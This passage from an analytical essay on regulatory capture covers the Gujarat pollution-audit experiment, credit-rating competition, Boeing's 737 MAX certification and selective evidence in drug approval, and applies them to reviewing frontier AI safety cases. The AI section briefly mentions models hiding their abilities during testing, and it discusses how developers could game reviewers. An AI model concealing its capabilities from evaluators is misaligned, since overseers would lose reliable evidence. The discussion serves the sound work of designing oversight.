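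A single mismatch proves little, however, because a plant's emissions vary from day to day, so the researchers scored each auditor over many readings. For each pollutant, they subtracted the back-check reading from the auditor's reading and divided the result by the standard deviation of the back-checks, a measure of how widely those readings spread. They averaged the scores for six water measures and three air pollutants separately, then took the mean of the two averages. A score of zero meant the auditor's readings matched the back-checks on average. Because positive and negative differences cancel out, an auditor could in principle offset an understated reading with an overstated one.

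To measure how honest auditors were under the old rules, the researchers also had the same colleges repeat readings at a sample of control plants, which still used those rules, late in the second year. Nobody told the auditors that this might happen, and the results did not reach the GPCB or affect anyone's pay. The researchers gave priority to control plants whose auditors also worked under the new rules, so the sample does not exactly represent all plants in Gujarat. About six months after the last audits, a final survey measured pollution at 408 plants.

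### False readings just below the limit

The clearest evidence of false reporting comes from readings of suspended particulate matter, the fine solids and droplets in smoke. The legal limit was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. At the control plants, auditors reported 73% of readings as between 75% and 100% of that limit, but only 19% of the back-checks fell in that range. The auditors reported 7% of plants as above the limit, but in the back-checks 59% were above it.

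The back-checks did not bunch just below the limit as the audits did, which counts against two innocent explanations. If plants had controlled their emissions just enough to stay legal, or the regulator had set the limit where most plants could narrowly meet it, both sets of readings would have bunched there. The back-checks also included more very low readings than the audits, which suggests that auditors wrote down a narrow pass by default, even for clean plants. A figure just under the limit took no effort to invent and probably attracted less attention than an implausibly good one.

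The plants' behaviour could still explain part of the gap, because they knew the audit dates in advance and could run their filters properly on the day. It would not explain why so many auditors reported nearly the same result, or why they charged less than the cost of sampling.

Across all pollutants, about 56% of back-check readings at control plants were within the legal limit, compared with about 85% of the auditors' readings. Duflo and colleagues describe the difference of 29 percentage points as the share of readings that auditors falsely reported as legal. If auditors erred only in the plants' favour, they hid about two-thirds of all violations.

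### What changed under the new rules

The new rules cut the share of false passes by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. On the same assumption as before, auditors now hid about one violation in seven. The bunching shrank, but auditors still placed 39% of particulate readings just under the limit, compared with 14% in the back-checks.

At the control plants, auditors' readings averaged 0.30 standard deviations below the back-checks, and the new rules removed nearly 70% of this understatement. Even a fraction of a standard deviation can matter. For one common measure of organic waste in water, 0.13 standard deviations is about 27 milligrams per litre, close to the legal limit of 30.

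Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, nine in the first year and 15 in the second. They were 18 percentage points less likely to report a legal reading at plants under the new rules than at plants under the old ones, so the improvement did not come mainly from better firms volunteering for the experiment. This comparison is also the best evidence here of capture through payment, because the same firm reported differently depending on who chose and paid it and whether anyone checked. Much of the bias in Gujarat went away when the incentives changed, although earlier researchers had suggested that auditors who are deeply involved with their clients find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial.

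Plants under the new rules also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. The reduction came mainly from water pollutants, and the change in air pollution was indistinguishable from zero. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by the economists' research network, J-PAL, puts the reduction at 28%. The 0.21 estimate depends partly on a few control plants with extremely high readings. When Duflo and colleagues capped the top 1% of readings, the effect fell to about 0.11 standard deviations. They argue that the extreme readings were real, because those plants had long records of violations.

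Hardly any plants moved from illegal to legal levels, because the reductions came from plants far above the limit. Penalties probably explain this. The GPCB issued closure warnings or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant exceeded the limit by less than half, but in more than 70% of cases where a plant exceeded it more than tenfold. Honest audits alone therefore gave plants slightly over the limit little reason to clean up.

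The new rules also did not stop plants from skipping the audit. Around 30% of plants filed no report in a given year under either set of rules. Some were ineligible or had closed, but others risked a penalty, and Duflo and colleagues found signs that especially dirty plants under the old rules were among those that did not file.

The researchers tentatively estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits worth about $7,300. The costs include back-checks, extra auditing and pollution control equipment, but not all the expense of cutting pollution. The estimated value of cleaner air and water depends on strong assumptions.

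The old system was also easy to improve on, because everyone involved already distrusted it and audit fees did not cover the cost of taking the measurements. The same reform would probably achieve less where auditors already do most of their work honestly.

### Separating the four parts

The researchers applied the new rules as a package. Measuring each part separately would have required more groups of plants, such as one with only random assignment and another with only back-checks, and 473 plants were too few for that. The experiment can therefore show that the package worked, but not how much each part contributed.

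Duflo and colleagues also argue that some parts of the reform would do little alone. If plants could still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still win auditors business, even with back-checks. If auditors were randomly assigned but paid too little, they could not afford to do the sampling. If they were paid more but not back-checked, they could keep the extra money, or pass some of it back to the plant, and go on inventing results. Duflo and colleagues cite a study of hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires in which higher wages reduced corruption only when the chance of an audit was reasonably high.

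The experiment offers some evidence on the effect of paying auditors for accuracy, because that pay began a year after the other changes. When the bonuses started, at the beginning of the second year, the pollution that auditors reported under the new rules jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the control plants. This was not a randomised comparison. The mix of participating firms had also shifted, and the researchers had shown auditors how their first-year readings scored, so feedback as well as money could have contributed to the jump.

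Weaker evidence suggests that inspecting auditors changes their behaviour on its own. Nobody back-checked the control plants until late in the second year. Once those checks began, audit firms that had recently had a client back-checked reported more accurately at other control plants, even though those plants still chose and paid them. Their accuracy did not change at plants under the new rules, where back-checks were already routine. Duflo and colleagues infer that the firms realised someone might check their work anywhere, but call this evidence tentative. If they are right, an inspection can improve reports even when its results carry no penalty, at least while auditors think a penalty might follow.

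### What Gujarat kept

In 2012 the GPCB's leadership approved assigning auditors at random, setting their fees in advance and having academics check their work. The reform also needed the High Court's approval, because the court had created the audit scheme, and that took three years. It took effect through an order of 23 January 2015, according to 3ie. Software now assigns auditors at random, and J-PAL notes that neither auditors nor regulators can influence the assignments.

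Gujarat did not adopt the whole package. 3ie found that, as of 2019, GPCB officials still examined audit reports on paper instead of sending academics to repeat the measurements. Officials gave no reason, but 3ie suggests a lack of money or staff, or the influence of existing auditors. Gujarat also dropped the central fund. In a notice, GPCB instructs plants to pay their assigned auditors directly and threatens legal action against plants that do not pay and auditors who overcharge. The changes approved in 2012 did not include the accuracy bonus.

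Random assignment and a set fee still stop a plant from dismissing a strict auditor or bargaining over the price. But without back-checks, an auditor can take a side payment or skip the sampling with little risk of detection. The 80% fall in false passes came from the full package, so it can't be assumed for the scheme that Gujarat runs. That scheme is still operating, and A.D. Patel Institute of Technology's *Environment Audit Cell* lists the college as a recognised auditor for 2026–27.

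Regulators in two other states, Odisha and Andhra Pradesh, consulted on versions of the scheme but had changed nothing by 2019, partly because they had no existing system of outside auditors to reform. In August 2025 India issued national audit rules that also assign auditors at random. According to *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025*, a commentary by two law students published by Law and Other Things, a government officer's report prevails over an auditor's if they conflict, and nobody has to publish the audits. An officer could therefore overrule an honest auditor's finding without outsiders seeing it, although the officer must give written reasons and get a senior official's approval.

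### Customers who shop for leniency

Other researchers have separately studied some of the pressures that the Gujarat reform tackled together. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) examines customers' freedom to go elsewhere, using 28 million vehicle emissions tests from more than 11,000 facilities. It reports that facilities with more competitors passed vehicles at higher rates and were more likely to lose customers whose vehicles they failed. This can happen without bribery if testers notice that strictness sends drivers to a rival.

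Bennett and colleagues argue that the problem is worse when testers cannot compete freely on price, because leniency is then one of the few things they can offer. A fixed fee alone is therefore risky. In Gujarat, it could have strengthened the competition to be lenient if firms had still chosen their own auditors. The vehicle study did not assign competitors to facilities at random, so other differences between facilities may explain part of the pattern.

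Credit rating agencies, which judge how likely borrowers are to repay their debts, face a similar pressure because the companies that issue the debt usually pay them. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, studied what happened when a third agency, Fitch, grew into a serious rival to Moody's and S&P. As issuers gained another choice of agency, the ratings from Moody's and S&P rose, matched the market's view of risk less closely and became worse at predicting default.

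Whether Fitch caused this is disputed, because it may have grown fastest in industries where ratings were changing for other reasons. *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2015) re-examines the evidence with that problem in mind and tests the opposing view that agencies refuse to inflate ratings in order to protect their reputations. For government debt, *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* found that ratings from S&P and Moody's were higher after Fitch gained market share but lower after another rival, DBRS, did. It also found that increased regulatory pressure on the agencies weakened any tendency to inflate ratings to win business, which fits the Gujarat evidence on inspecting auditors.

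Two studies that Duflo and colleagues cite come closer to isolating the effect of payment. Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies by an agency that issuers pay and an agency that investors pay. Their ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake. Griffin and Tang found that, within a single agency, the team that monitored existing ratings judged complex debt products more accurately than the team closer to the business. Neither study used random assignment, but both compared judgements of the same kind of borrower or product made under different commercial pressures.

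### What carries over to the review of AI

The conflict of interest is the part of the Gujarat case that applies most directly to frontier AI. If a developer chooses and pays the reviewer of its safety case, the reviewer has the same reason as a Gujarat auditor to build a reputation for leniency. Gujarat had rotation limits, qualification requirements and the threat of losing a licence, and these did not stop auditors from doing so. Price may also be a useful warning sign. If a review is priced well below the cost of reading the safety case and repeating its main tests, a regulator can suspect that nobody will do that work.

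Random assignment needs a pool of reviewers, and Gujarat had 42 participating audit firms in the first year and 34 in the second. If only three or four organisations can assess a frontier training run, they will review the same few developers repeatedly, and each will know who might offer it other work. A reviewer also needs time to learn how a developer's systems operate. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where this learning takes a long time, as in financial auditing, but these also give the reviewer and developer more time to become close.

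Frontier AI developers would also have a far stronger incentive to corrupt their reviewers than the Gujarat plants had. The Gujarat auditors earned about $900 per plant, and a plant's gain from a false reading was small compared with the $500m that approval of a training run was worth in the earlier illustration. Random assignment and back-checks raise the bribe needed to corrupt a reviewer, but a very rich applicant may still be able to afford it.

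An approval regime would be stricter than the Gujarat system in one respect. A plant in Gujarat could keep operating without filing an audit and hope that nobody acted, but a developer that filed no safety case would not have permission to train. Refusing approval would also penalize the developer automatically, so honest reviews would matter even if the regulator rarely imposed fines.

Back-checks suit the parts of a safety case that rest on repeatable measurements. A second team can rerun an automated capability test on the same model with the same settings and compare the scores, much as an engineering college resampled a chimney. But reruns would not catch selective evidence. The suspicious bunching in Gujarat stood out because hundreds of plants each reported on several pollutants. A regulator might receive only a handful of safety cases a year, so a similar pattern would be harder to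 spot.

A safety case also contains judgements that nobody can check by measurement. Suppose one reviewer accepts a new argument that a model could not hide its abilities during testing, and a second reviewer rejects it. Their disagreement doesn't prove that the first reviewer was dishonest or even wrong, because experts may not agree on the answer. Paying reviewers for accuracy would then mean paying them for agreement, which would encourage them to guess what their colleagues will say. A reviewer who noticed a flaw that everyone else had missed would lose money for reporting it.

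A possible substitute comes from a theoretical paper by Rahman, which Duflo and colleagues cite. In Rahman's scheme, the person in charge secretly changes something at random and sees whether the monitor reports it. An AI regulator could do this by giving reviewers a practice safety case with a deliberate error, such as a threshold that does not follow from the evidence, and recording who finds it. Because the regulator would know the right answer, it could test whether reviewers read carefully and report what they find. The test would reveal much less about how well they judge an argument whose flaws the regulator does not already know.

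## What Boeing told its regulator about the 737 MAX

When Boeing applied for approval of its 737 MAX airliner, its own employees did much of the checking on behalf of the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), whereas Gujarat's auditors came from outside the plants they checked. An American airliner cannot carry passengers until the FAA certifies its design, and the FAA certified the MAX in March 2017. A MAX flown by Lion Air crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, and one flown by Ethiopian Airlines crashed in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people.

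The most detailed account of the certification is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic staff wrote it, and its Republican members called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. But the report's main findings are based on Boeing's emails and minutes, and it includes many of Boeing's replies.

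### The software and the price of a simulator

In 2011 Boeing decided to compete with a new, more fuel-efficient Airbus by putting larger engines on the 737 instead of designing a new aircraft. The 737 sits low to the ground, so Boeing had to mount the engines further forward and higher up. When the nose was already steeply raised, engine thrust could now push it up further and risk a stall, in which the wings lose lift. The control column also slackened during a test manoeuvre in which the FAA requires smooth handling.

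Boeing's remedy was software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS. It tilted the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. MCAS relied on only one of the two sensors that measure the angle between the aircraft and the oncoming air. If that sensor wrongly indicated a steep angle, MCAS pushed the nose down, and did so again after the pilots raised it. On the Lion Air flight it activated more than 20 times.

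Boeing also wanted airlines to be able to move their 737 pilots to the MAX cheaply. The FAA grades the extra training for a new version of an aircraft from Level A, which can mean reading a bulletin, to Level E, which requires a full flight simulator or the aircraft itself. Boeing aimed for Level B, which pilots can complete on a computer. Michael Teal, the MAX's chief project engineer, told committee staff that this was a "design objective".

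Under a December 2011 contract with Southwest Airlines, Boeing had to cut the price of each MAX by at least $1m if the FAA required simulator training. Southwest had 200 firm orders and options on 191 more, so the clause could have cost Boeing between $200m and nearly $400m. The FAA's decision was worth at least that much to Boeing (V in the deterrence inequality), because other airlines wanted cheap training too. In July 2014 Boeing announced that experienced 737 pilots would not need a simulator course, although the FAA was still questioning this and did not provisionally agree to Level B until August 2016.

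### "An addition to Speed Trim"

In May 2013 a group of Boeing employees discussed what to call MCAS. They complained in Boeing's tracking database that every new "buzzword" meant changed manuals and training, which cost money. According to an email summarizing the discussion, emphasizing MCAS as a new function might lead to "greater certification and training impact". The group decided to use the name only inside Boeing and to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to Speed Trim, an existing system that also moved the stabilizer. A Boeing employee authorized to act for the FAA agreed to the plan.

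Describing MCAS as part of the Speed Trim system was technically accurate, but MCAS moved the stabilizer faster than the rest of the system did, and for a different purpose. This was still tailoring, because the employees chose the description for its effect on the regulator and recorded that reason in their minutes.

Boeing replied to the House committee that its staff had repeatedly disclosed MCAS by name to the FAA, foreign regulators and customers, and had told them it was new. Committee staff accepted that Boeing had not hidden the software's existence, and that no senior officials attended the 2013 meeting, but they objected to how Boeing had explained MCAS. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international panel of aviation regulators, thought that FAA engineers who fully understood MCAS would probably have demanded an issue paper, a document that examines an unusual design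 question. Boeing and the FAA produced 88 issue papers on the MAX, but none specifically on MCAS. The panel believed that such a paper would probably have revealed that the stabilizer could overpower the pilots' main pitch control. The panel was judging what might have happened, but it identified a specific check that the milder description helped Boeing avoid.

### How MCAS became more powerful

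In the original design, MCAS worked only at high speed and in unusual manoeuvres, and it could move the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees. Test pilots later found that the MAX also handled badly near a stall at low speed. On 30 March 2016, Teal and the head of the MAX programme, Keith Leverkuhn, approved a redesign that let MCAS work at low speed and move the stabilizer by up to 2.5 degrees.

After redesigning MCAS, Boeing did not repeat its analysis of what would happen if parts of the system failed. Teal later said that when he approved the change, he did not know that MCAS relied on a single sensor or could activate repeatedly. Boeing had already built a version with more safeguards for a military tanker. That version used at least two sensors, activated only once at a time and let pilots override it by pulling back on the stick.

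About three hours after Boeing managers approved a redesign of MCAS, Mark Forkner, the company's chief technical pilot for the 737, asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the flight crew manual. Boeing argued that MCAS operated far outside normal flight, but this was much less true of the redesigned version. The FAA official who agreed to the removal did not know about the redesign. Committee staff could not establish whether Forkner knew about it, or whether anyone had coordinated the two decisions.

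Boeing's engineers raised the right doubts. In December 2015, one asked whether a single faulty sensor could mislead MCAS. After a test flight in June 2016, the same engineer raised concerns about repeated activation. When someone asked about faulty sensor data, a colleague wrongly replied that MCAS would shut down immediately. Another colleague wrote that pilots might fight the system and leave the stabilizer badly out of position, but did not consider this a safety problem. Participants at a meeting on 22 June concluded that no redesign was necessary. In safety-case terms, the engineers had found defeaters, which are specific doubts that would break the argument if true. Their colleagues dismissed these doubts without telling the FAA.

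### Four seconds or ten

Under FAA guidance, no single failure should cause a catastrophe, meaning multiple deaths and normally the loss of the aircraft. MCAS could therefore rely on a single sensor only if a false activation was rated less severe than catastrophic. Boeing rated a false activation in normal flight as "major", two levels below catastrophic, so it did not have to add a second sensor.

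The grade rested on Boeing's assumption that pilots would recognize a false activation as a runaway stabilizer, a known fault with a standard procedure, and respond within about four seconds. FAA guidance supported that figure, but the international panel found no studies to support it. A failed sensor also sets off many apparently unrelated warnings, which a runaway stabilizer normally does not. The National Transportation Safety Board, the American accident investigator, found that Boeing had never tested how the combined warnings would affect a crew.

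Boeing did have a contrary result from a simulator session in 2012. One test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation and called the outcome "catastrophic". In another run, a pilot who worked more closely with a colleague responded in about four seconds. The engineer who reported the session asked whether pilots who knew about MCAS and were trained in it would react fast enough, or whether Boeing should grade an unwanted activation as catastrophic. Boeing later removed MCAS from the manual, so airline pilots had neither the knowledge nor the training.

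Boeing cited the slow reaction in six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, but committee staff found no evidence that anyone reported it to the FAA. Boeing said no rule required it to. The reaction contradicted the assumption behind the grade, and a reviewer who saw it could have asked for more tests, although one slow response does not show how most airline crews would react, and this one came from a test of the weaker, original MCAS. Whatever Boeing's motive, leaving the reaction out had the same effect as deliberately selecting favorable evidence.

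### Employees who reviewed for the FAA

The FAA lets approved employees of a manufacturer judge on its behalf whether designs meet its rules. At Boeing these employees are called authorized representatives. By November 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the MAX's 91 certification plans to Boeing. It initially kept two important safety analyses that covered MCAS, but it delegated final approval of one in December 2016. It delegated final approval of the other in January 2017, after rejecting a draft that needed corrections. The FAA certified the aircraft two months later.

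Delegation is practical because manufacturers' engineers know the designs, and Insurance Journal's *Federal Aviation Safety Oversight Remains Weak, Vulnerable, Says Watchdog* (2021) reported that the FAA still struggled with limited engineering resources. But the representatives depend on the applicant for their pay and careers, as would AI company staff who reviewed their employer's training runs. In an internal Boeing survey in 2016, 39% of the representatives who responded perceived "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. These figures measure perceptions, and people who felt pressure may have been more likely to respond, but the survey came from Boeing rather than its critics.

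The House committee documented four instances on the MAX in which representatives did not pass on information that the FAA could have used. At least four representatives knew about the ten-second test. Another agreed to let Boeing wait until 2020 to repair an alert that should have told pilots when the two sensors disagreed. Boeing had discovered in August 2017 that the alert did not work on most MAX aircraft, but it did not tell the FAA or its customers until after the first crash. Some of these omissions broke no rule, because representatives had to judge compliance but not always report doubts.

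Committee staff also found that FAA managers had overruled their own specialists in Boeing's favour, including on lightning protection for its 787 airliner, and called this regulatory capture. In a draft FAA survey from 2020, 43% of the safety staff who responded thought the agency delegated too much to industry. Independent engineers inside a regulator therefore do not guarantee an independent decision if their managers can overrule them.

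### No reviewer held the whole argument

Many people received evidence about MCAS, but each had a different question to answer, and important facts did not reach the people who needed them.

| Who decided | What they had to decide | What they lacked |
|---|---|---|
| FAA certification engineers | Whether the flight controls were safe | Key details of MCAS's inputs and power |
| The FAA's Aircraft Evaluation Group | What pilots needed to learn | The 2016 redesign |
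| Boeing's chief project engineer | Whether to approve the redesign | The reliance on one sensor and the ten-second test |

The FAA group deciding on training read that MCAS would almost never operate, so it had little reason to put MCAS in a manual. Engineers reading the hazard assessment saw a fault that pilots would quickly correct. Only someone with both accounts, the redesign and the simulator result could see that the safety of MCAS depended on pilots who had never heard of it. Boeing says it told the FAA several times about the expansion to low speeds, and that FAA staff saw it during test flights. That may be true even if the training group did not know, since it was a separate part of the agency. But the international panel found that Boeing had not updated the certification plans and some safety documents to describe the change.

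Boeing could benefit from this division even if nobody planned it. The 2013 minutes show that Boeing chose its words deliberately, but the committee found no plan to send different facts to different FAA offices. Poor communication within Boeing and the FAA could produce much the same result. A single safety case would make such gaps easier to see if the applicant had to resubmit the whole argument after a major change and one reviewer had to read all of it.

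Even with better information, the FAA might not have acted in time. In December 2018, after the first crash, it estimated that an uncorrected MCAS could cause 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. By then Boeing had told the agency about several gaps in Boeing's safety analysis. The FAA let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix, and the second crash came three months later.

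### The pilot's messages and his acquittal

Forkner's messages became the best-known evidence in the affair. In November 2016 he wrote to an FAA official that he was "jedi-mind tricking regulators" into accepting training the FAA had already accepted. In March 2017 he told colleagues that Boeing would go "face to face" with any regulator who tried to require simulator training. Later that year he boasted about how much money he saved Boeing by talking airlines out of such training.

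In a more damaging exchange, also in November 2016, Forkner told a colleague after a simulator session that MCAS was now active at low speed, so he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". Two months later he asked the FAA to delete MCAS from the tables of training differences between the MAX and its predecessor. Prosecutors argued that by then he knew the FAA misunderstood MCAS and chose not to correct the error. Deccan Herald reported that his lawyers blamed the exchange on a faulty simulator and denied that he had misled regulators.

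A federal jury in Texas acquitted Forkner of wire fraud in March 2022 after less than two hours of deliberation. His lawyers had argued that he was a scapegoat and that Boeing's engineers had not told him about the redesign. No Boeing executive faced criminal charges over the MAX. The acquittal means only that prosecutors did not prove their case, not that the FAA was properly informed. It also shows how hard it is to punish an individual when a company's knowledge is spread among many employees, because the person who speaks to the regulator can plausibly say that he didn't know.

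### What the company paid

In January 2021 Boeing settled a criminal charge of conspiring to defraud the FAA's Aircraft Evaluation Group. The settlement came to more than $2.5bn, of which only $243.6m was a criminal penalty, according to AIN's *Boeing To Pay $2.5 billion in Penalties for 737 Max Misdeeds* (2021). Another $1.77bn was compensation for airlines, and $500m went to a fund for the victims' families. Michigan Public's *Boeing To Pay $2.5 Billion Settlement Over Deadly 737 Max Crashes* (2021) reports that Boeing admitted misconduct without pleading guilty. Prosecutors agreed to drop the charge after three years if the company kept to the terms.

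A Justice Department official said that Boeing's employees had chosen "profit over candor", according to The Star's *U.S. Justice Department fines Boeing 2.5 bln USD for coverup* (2021). But the department focused on two technical pilots and said that senior management had not facilitated the deception, while committee staff described concealment and commercial pressure across the programme. The two inquiries had different tasks, since prosecutors needed a crime they could prove and the committee could criticize legal conduct.

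The criminal penalty was only slightly more than the $200m that Boeing would have owed Southwest on its firm orders. A penalty of about that size deters a company only if it is nearly certain to be caught. Boeing's total losses were far larger because regulators grounded the MAX for 20 months and airlines demanded compensation, but those losses followed from the crashes. If the sensors had not failed, Boeing would probably have kept the benefit of the cheaper training without anyone examining how the company had obtained it.

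The case continued for almost five more years. In May 2024, after a panel blew out of a MAX in flight, the department declared that Boeing had breached the agreement, as Compliance Week reported. Boeing agreed to plead guilty, but a judge rejected the plea deal in December 2024. The department then chose not to prosecute, in return for commitments worth about $1.1bn, including more money for the families and for Boeing's safety and compliance programmes. In November 2025 the judge dismissed the charge, leaving Boeing without a conviction, although he wrote that he did not think the dismissal served the public interest.

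### The reform of 2020

Whether the MAX's certification broke the rules is separate from whether Boeing committed fraud. The Transportation Department's Inspector General concluded in *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* (2021) that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process. The Inspector General also found that the FAA did not completely understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. An unfinished FAA review also found no breach of the certification rules. The House committee took such findings as proof that the rules were inadequate.

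Congress changed them in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Several provisions respond directly to the story of MCAS:

- Applicants must tell the FAA about any system that can change an aircraft's flight path without a command from the pilots, including how it can fail.
- The FAA must check the assumptions about human behaviour behind a critical system before it delegates the safety assessment.
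- The FAA must approve each employee who reviews on its behalf, and manufacturers may not interfere with their work.

These rules make it harder to present a powerful system as a small addition, or to let a manufacturer's employees approve an untested assumption about pilots. They also make some failures to disclose information violations in themselves, so a prosecutor no longer has to prove intent to deceive in those cases. They also add work for an agency that already lacked engineers. The Act set a deadline after which new airliners needed a modern crew alerting system, but in December 2022 Congress exempted two more versions of the MAX in return for other safety improvements.

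There is little evidence of the reform's effect. Two months after it passed, the Inspector General found that "much work remains" (Gates, 2021, *Watchdog highlights ‘weaknesses’ in FAA oversight, urges further reform*), but that was too early to judge the new law. The fuselage panel that blew out in January 2024 was missing bolts, a manufacturing failure that is weak evidence of how the FAA now reviews designs. The most relevant evidence is a February 2024 report by an expert panel that the Act created. It found that Boeing had reorganized the management of its representatives, which reduced the opportunities for interference and retaliation. Boeing could still retaliate through salaries and through the rankings that decide who loses work first in a downturn.

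## Selective evidence in drug approval and the rules against it

As far as House investigators could tell, Boeing never told the FAA about one pilot's slow reaction in a simulator. Leaving results out can help an applicant more when it runs many tests, because some will go well by luck. Suppose a bad product has a 5% chance of passing a certain test. If the applicant runs ten independent tests and reports only the best result, its chance of having a pass to report rises to 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, without falsifying anything.

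A pass means much less when applicants can run several tests and report only the best. Suppose half of all products are bad, and a single test passes 80% of good products and 5% of bad ones. If every applicant runs one test, about 6% of the products that pass are bad. If every applicant runs ten and reports the best, about 29% are.

Requiring two passes helps less than it seems to. If a bad product has a 5% chance of passing each test, it passes both of two tests 0.25% of the time, but it passes at least two of ten tests 8.6% of the time. A reviewer could compensate by making each test harder, but would have to know how many tests were run. With ten tests, cutting a bad product's chance of passing each one to 0.5% would bring its chance of passing at least one back to about 5%.

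These figures apply to independent tests. Ten analyses of the same trial use the same patients, so their results tend to agree and the applicant gains less from choosing among them. But an extra analysis takes almost no work, so a company can try hundreds.

### When a reviewer can force disclosure

In separate 1981 papers, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed that a sceptical reviewer can sometimes get applicants to disclose every result without a rule requiring it. Suppose the reviewer knows that an applicant has run one test, scored from 0 to 100, and that the applicant can withhold the score but can't fake it. If the reviewer treated a missing score as 50, the average, every applicant who scored above 50 would report. The reviewer would then lower its estimate for a missing score to 25, the average of the remaining applicants, and those between 25 and 50 would report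 too. This repeats until only an applicant with a score of zero has nothing to gain by reporting.

Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that this breaks down if the reviewer is unsure whether the applicant has a score. An applicant with a bad result can then pretend it never ran the test. Suppose scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and the reviewer thinks there is a 50% chance that the test took place. In equilibrium, the reviewer treats silence as equivalent to a score of about 41, and applicants hide everything lower. If the reviewer is 90% sure that the test took place, applicants hide only scores below about 24. The reviewer's estimate is right on average, but the reviewer cannot tell an applicant that failed from one that never tested.

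Scepticism therefore works much better when the reviewer has an independent record of which tests exist. Pre-registration provides this record by requiring the applicant to list each test and its pass criterion before running it, so the reviewer can see when a result is missing or altered.

### Gaining from an honest report

An applicant can influence the outcome even if it has to report every result, because it usually chooses the test. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) illustrates this with a prosecutor who must disclose all the findings of an investigation but decides how to investigate. Suppose 30% of defendants are guilty, and the judge convicts whenever guilt is at least as likely as innocence. A perfectly accurate investigation would lead to 30 convictions per 100 defendants. The prosecutor gets more convictions from one that incriminates every guilty defendant and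 three in seven innocent ones, so that 30 guilty and 30 innocent people look guilty. The judge knows how the investigation works but still convicts all 60, because each is 50% likely to be guilty.

A developer could use a safety test in the same way. Suppose the reviewer believes that 60% of proposed training runs are safe and approves a run only when at least 90% confident that it is safe. A perfect test would pass 60% of runs. If the developer instead chooses a test that passes every safe run and one in six unsafe runs, the reviewer approves about 66.7% of runs. Exactly 90% of those are safe, which meets the reviewer's threshold.

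The highest pass rate the developer can achieve is the reviewer's initial confidence divided by the approval bar, here 0.6 / 0.9, or about 66.7%. With a bar of 99%, the highest pass rate falls to 60.6%, and only about 1.5% of unsafe runs pass. If the bar were only 50%, the reviewer's initial confidence of 60% would already be enough for approval, and the developer would have no reason to test or provide evidence.

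If the benefits of approval just balance the risks at 90%, then even with the 90% bar, approving every run that passes the developer's test is worth no more to the reviewer than refusing every application. The reviewer can do better by choosing the test or by committing in advance to a stricter bar.

Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the applicant can tune the test precisely, that it doesn't already know the answer, and that both sides start with the same beliefs. Drug companies have less precise tools, such as choosing which patients to enrol, what to compare the drug with and how long to follow the patients. The calculation therefore gives an upper limit on what an applicant can gain under those assumptions.

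### When the applicant stops testing

An applicant that can decide when to stop collecting evidence doesn't need a cleverly designed test. *Research and the Approval Process* (Henry and Ottaviani, 2019) models a company that pays for research as it goes, with every result public. The company stops as soon as the reviewer's confidence reaches the approval bar, because more research could only put the approval at risk. If research is free and the company loses nothing by waiting, stopping at the right moment gives it the same pass rate as Kamenica and Gentzkow's ideal test. In the example above, one unsafe run in six would again get through.

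If research costs money, the company also gives up when the results are bad enough, and it gives up sooner if the bar is higher. Suppose that with a 90% bar it abandons a run once the reviewer's confidence falls from 60% to 30%. Half of the runs then win approval, but the company abandons a quarter of the safe ones. If a 99% bar makes it give up at 40%, the share of unsafe runs that win approval falls from 12.5% to under 1%, but only about a third of all runs win approval and the company abandons 44% of the safe ones. The 30% and 40% figures are invented for illustration.

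Henry and Ottaviani compare three arrangements that roughly match the history of American drug approval. In the early twentieth century, companies presented their evidence to doctors, who could accept or reject a drug but could not demand more research. After 1938 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could ask for further evidence when it was dissatisfied. After 1962 it could also set standards before the research began.

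In Henry and Ottaviani's model, a reviewer does better by committing to a standard in advance than by asking for more evidence each time. The reviewer sets the standard slightly lower than it would otherwise insist on, and the company does more research in return, so both benefit. They also find that when research is expensive enough, total welfare is highest if the company can make one take-it-or-leave-it request. But total welfare here includes the company's profits, so a regulator concerned mainly with public safety need not accept that conclusion.

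In the model, the company's private results are equivalent to public ones only if the company can disclose them verifiably and the reviewer can see how long the research lasted. As in Dye's work, the reviewer has to know how much testing took place.

All these models assume a perfectly rational reviewer. *Persuasion Bias in Science* describes a laboratory experiment in which some participants played researchers, who could manipulate the choice of sample to win approval, and others played evaluators, who judged the results. The researchers behaved as the theory predicted and always benefited from being able to manipulate. The evaluators' behavior differed significantly from the predictions, so real reviewers may do better or worse than these models predict.

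### Antidepressant trials on file and in print

Researchers can use the FDA's files to measure how much drug companies leave out when they can choose what to publish. A company seeking approval for a new drug must give the FDA the results of all its mid-stage and late-stage trials, but for a long time it could publish whichever ones it liked. In 2008 the psychiatrist Erick Turner and his colleagues compared the FDA's records of 74 trials of 12 antidepressants with what had appeared in journals.

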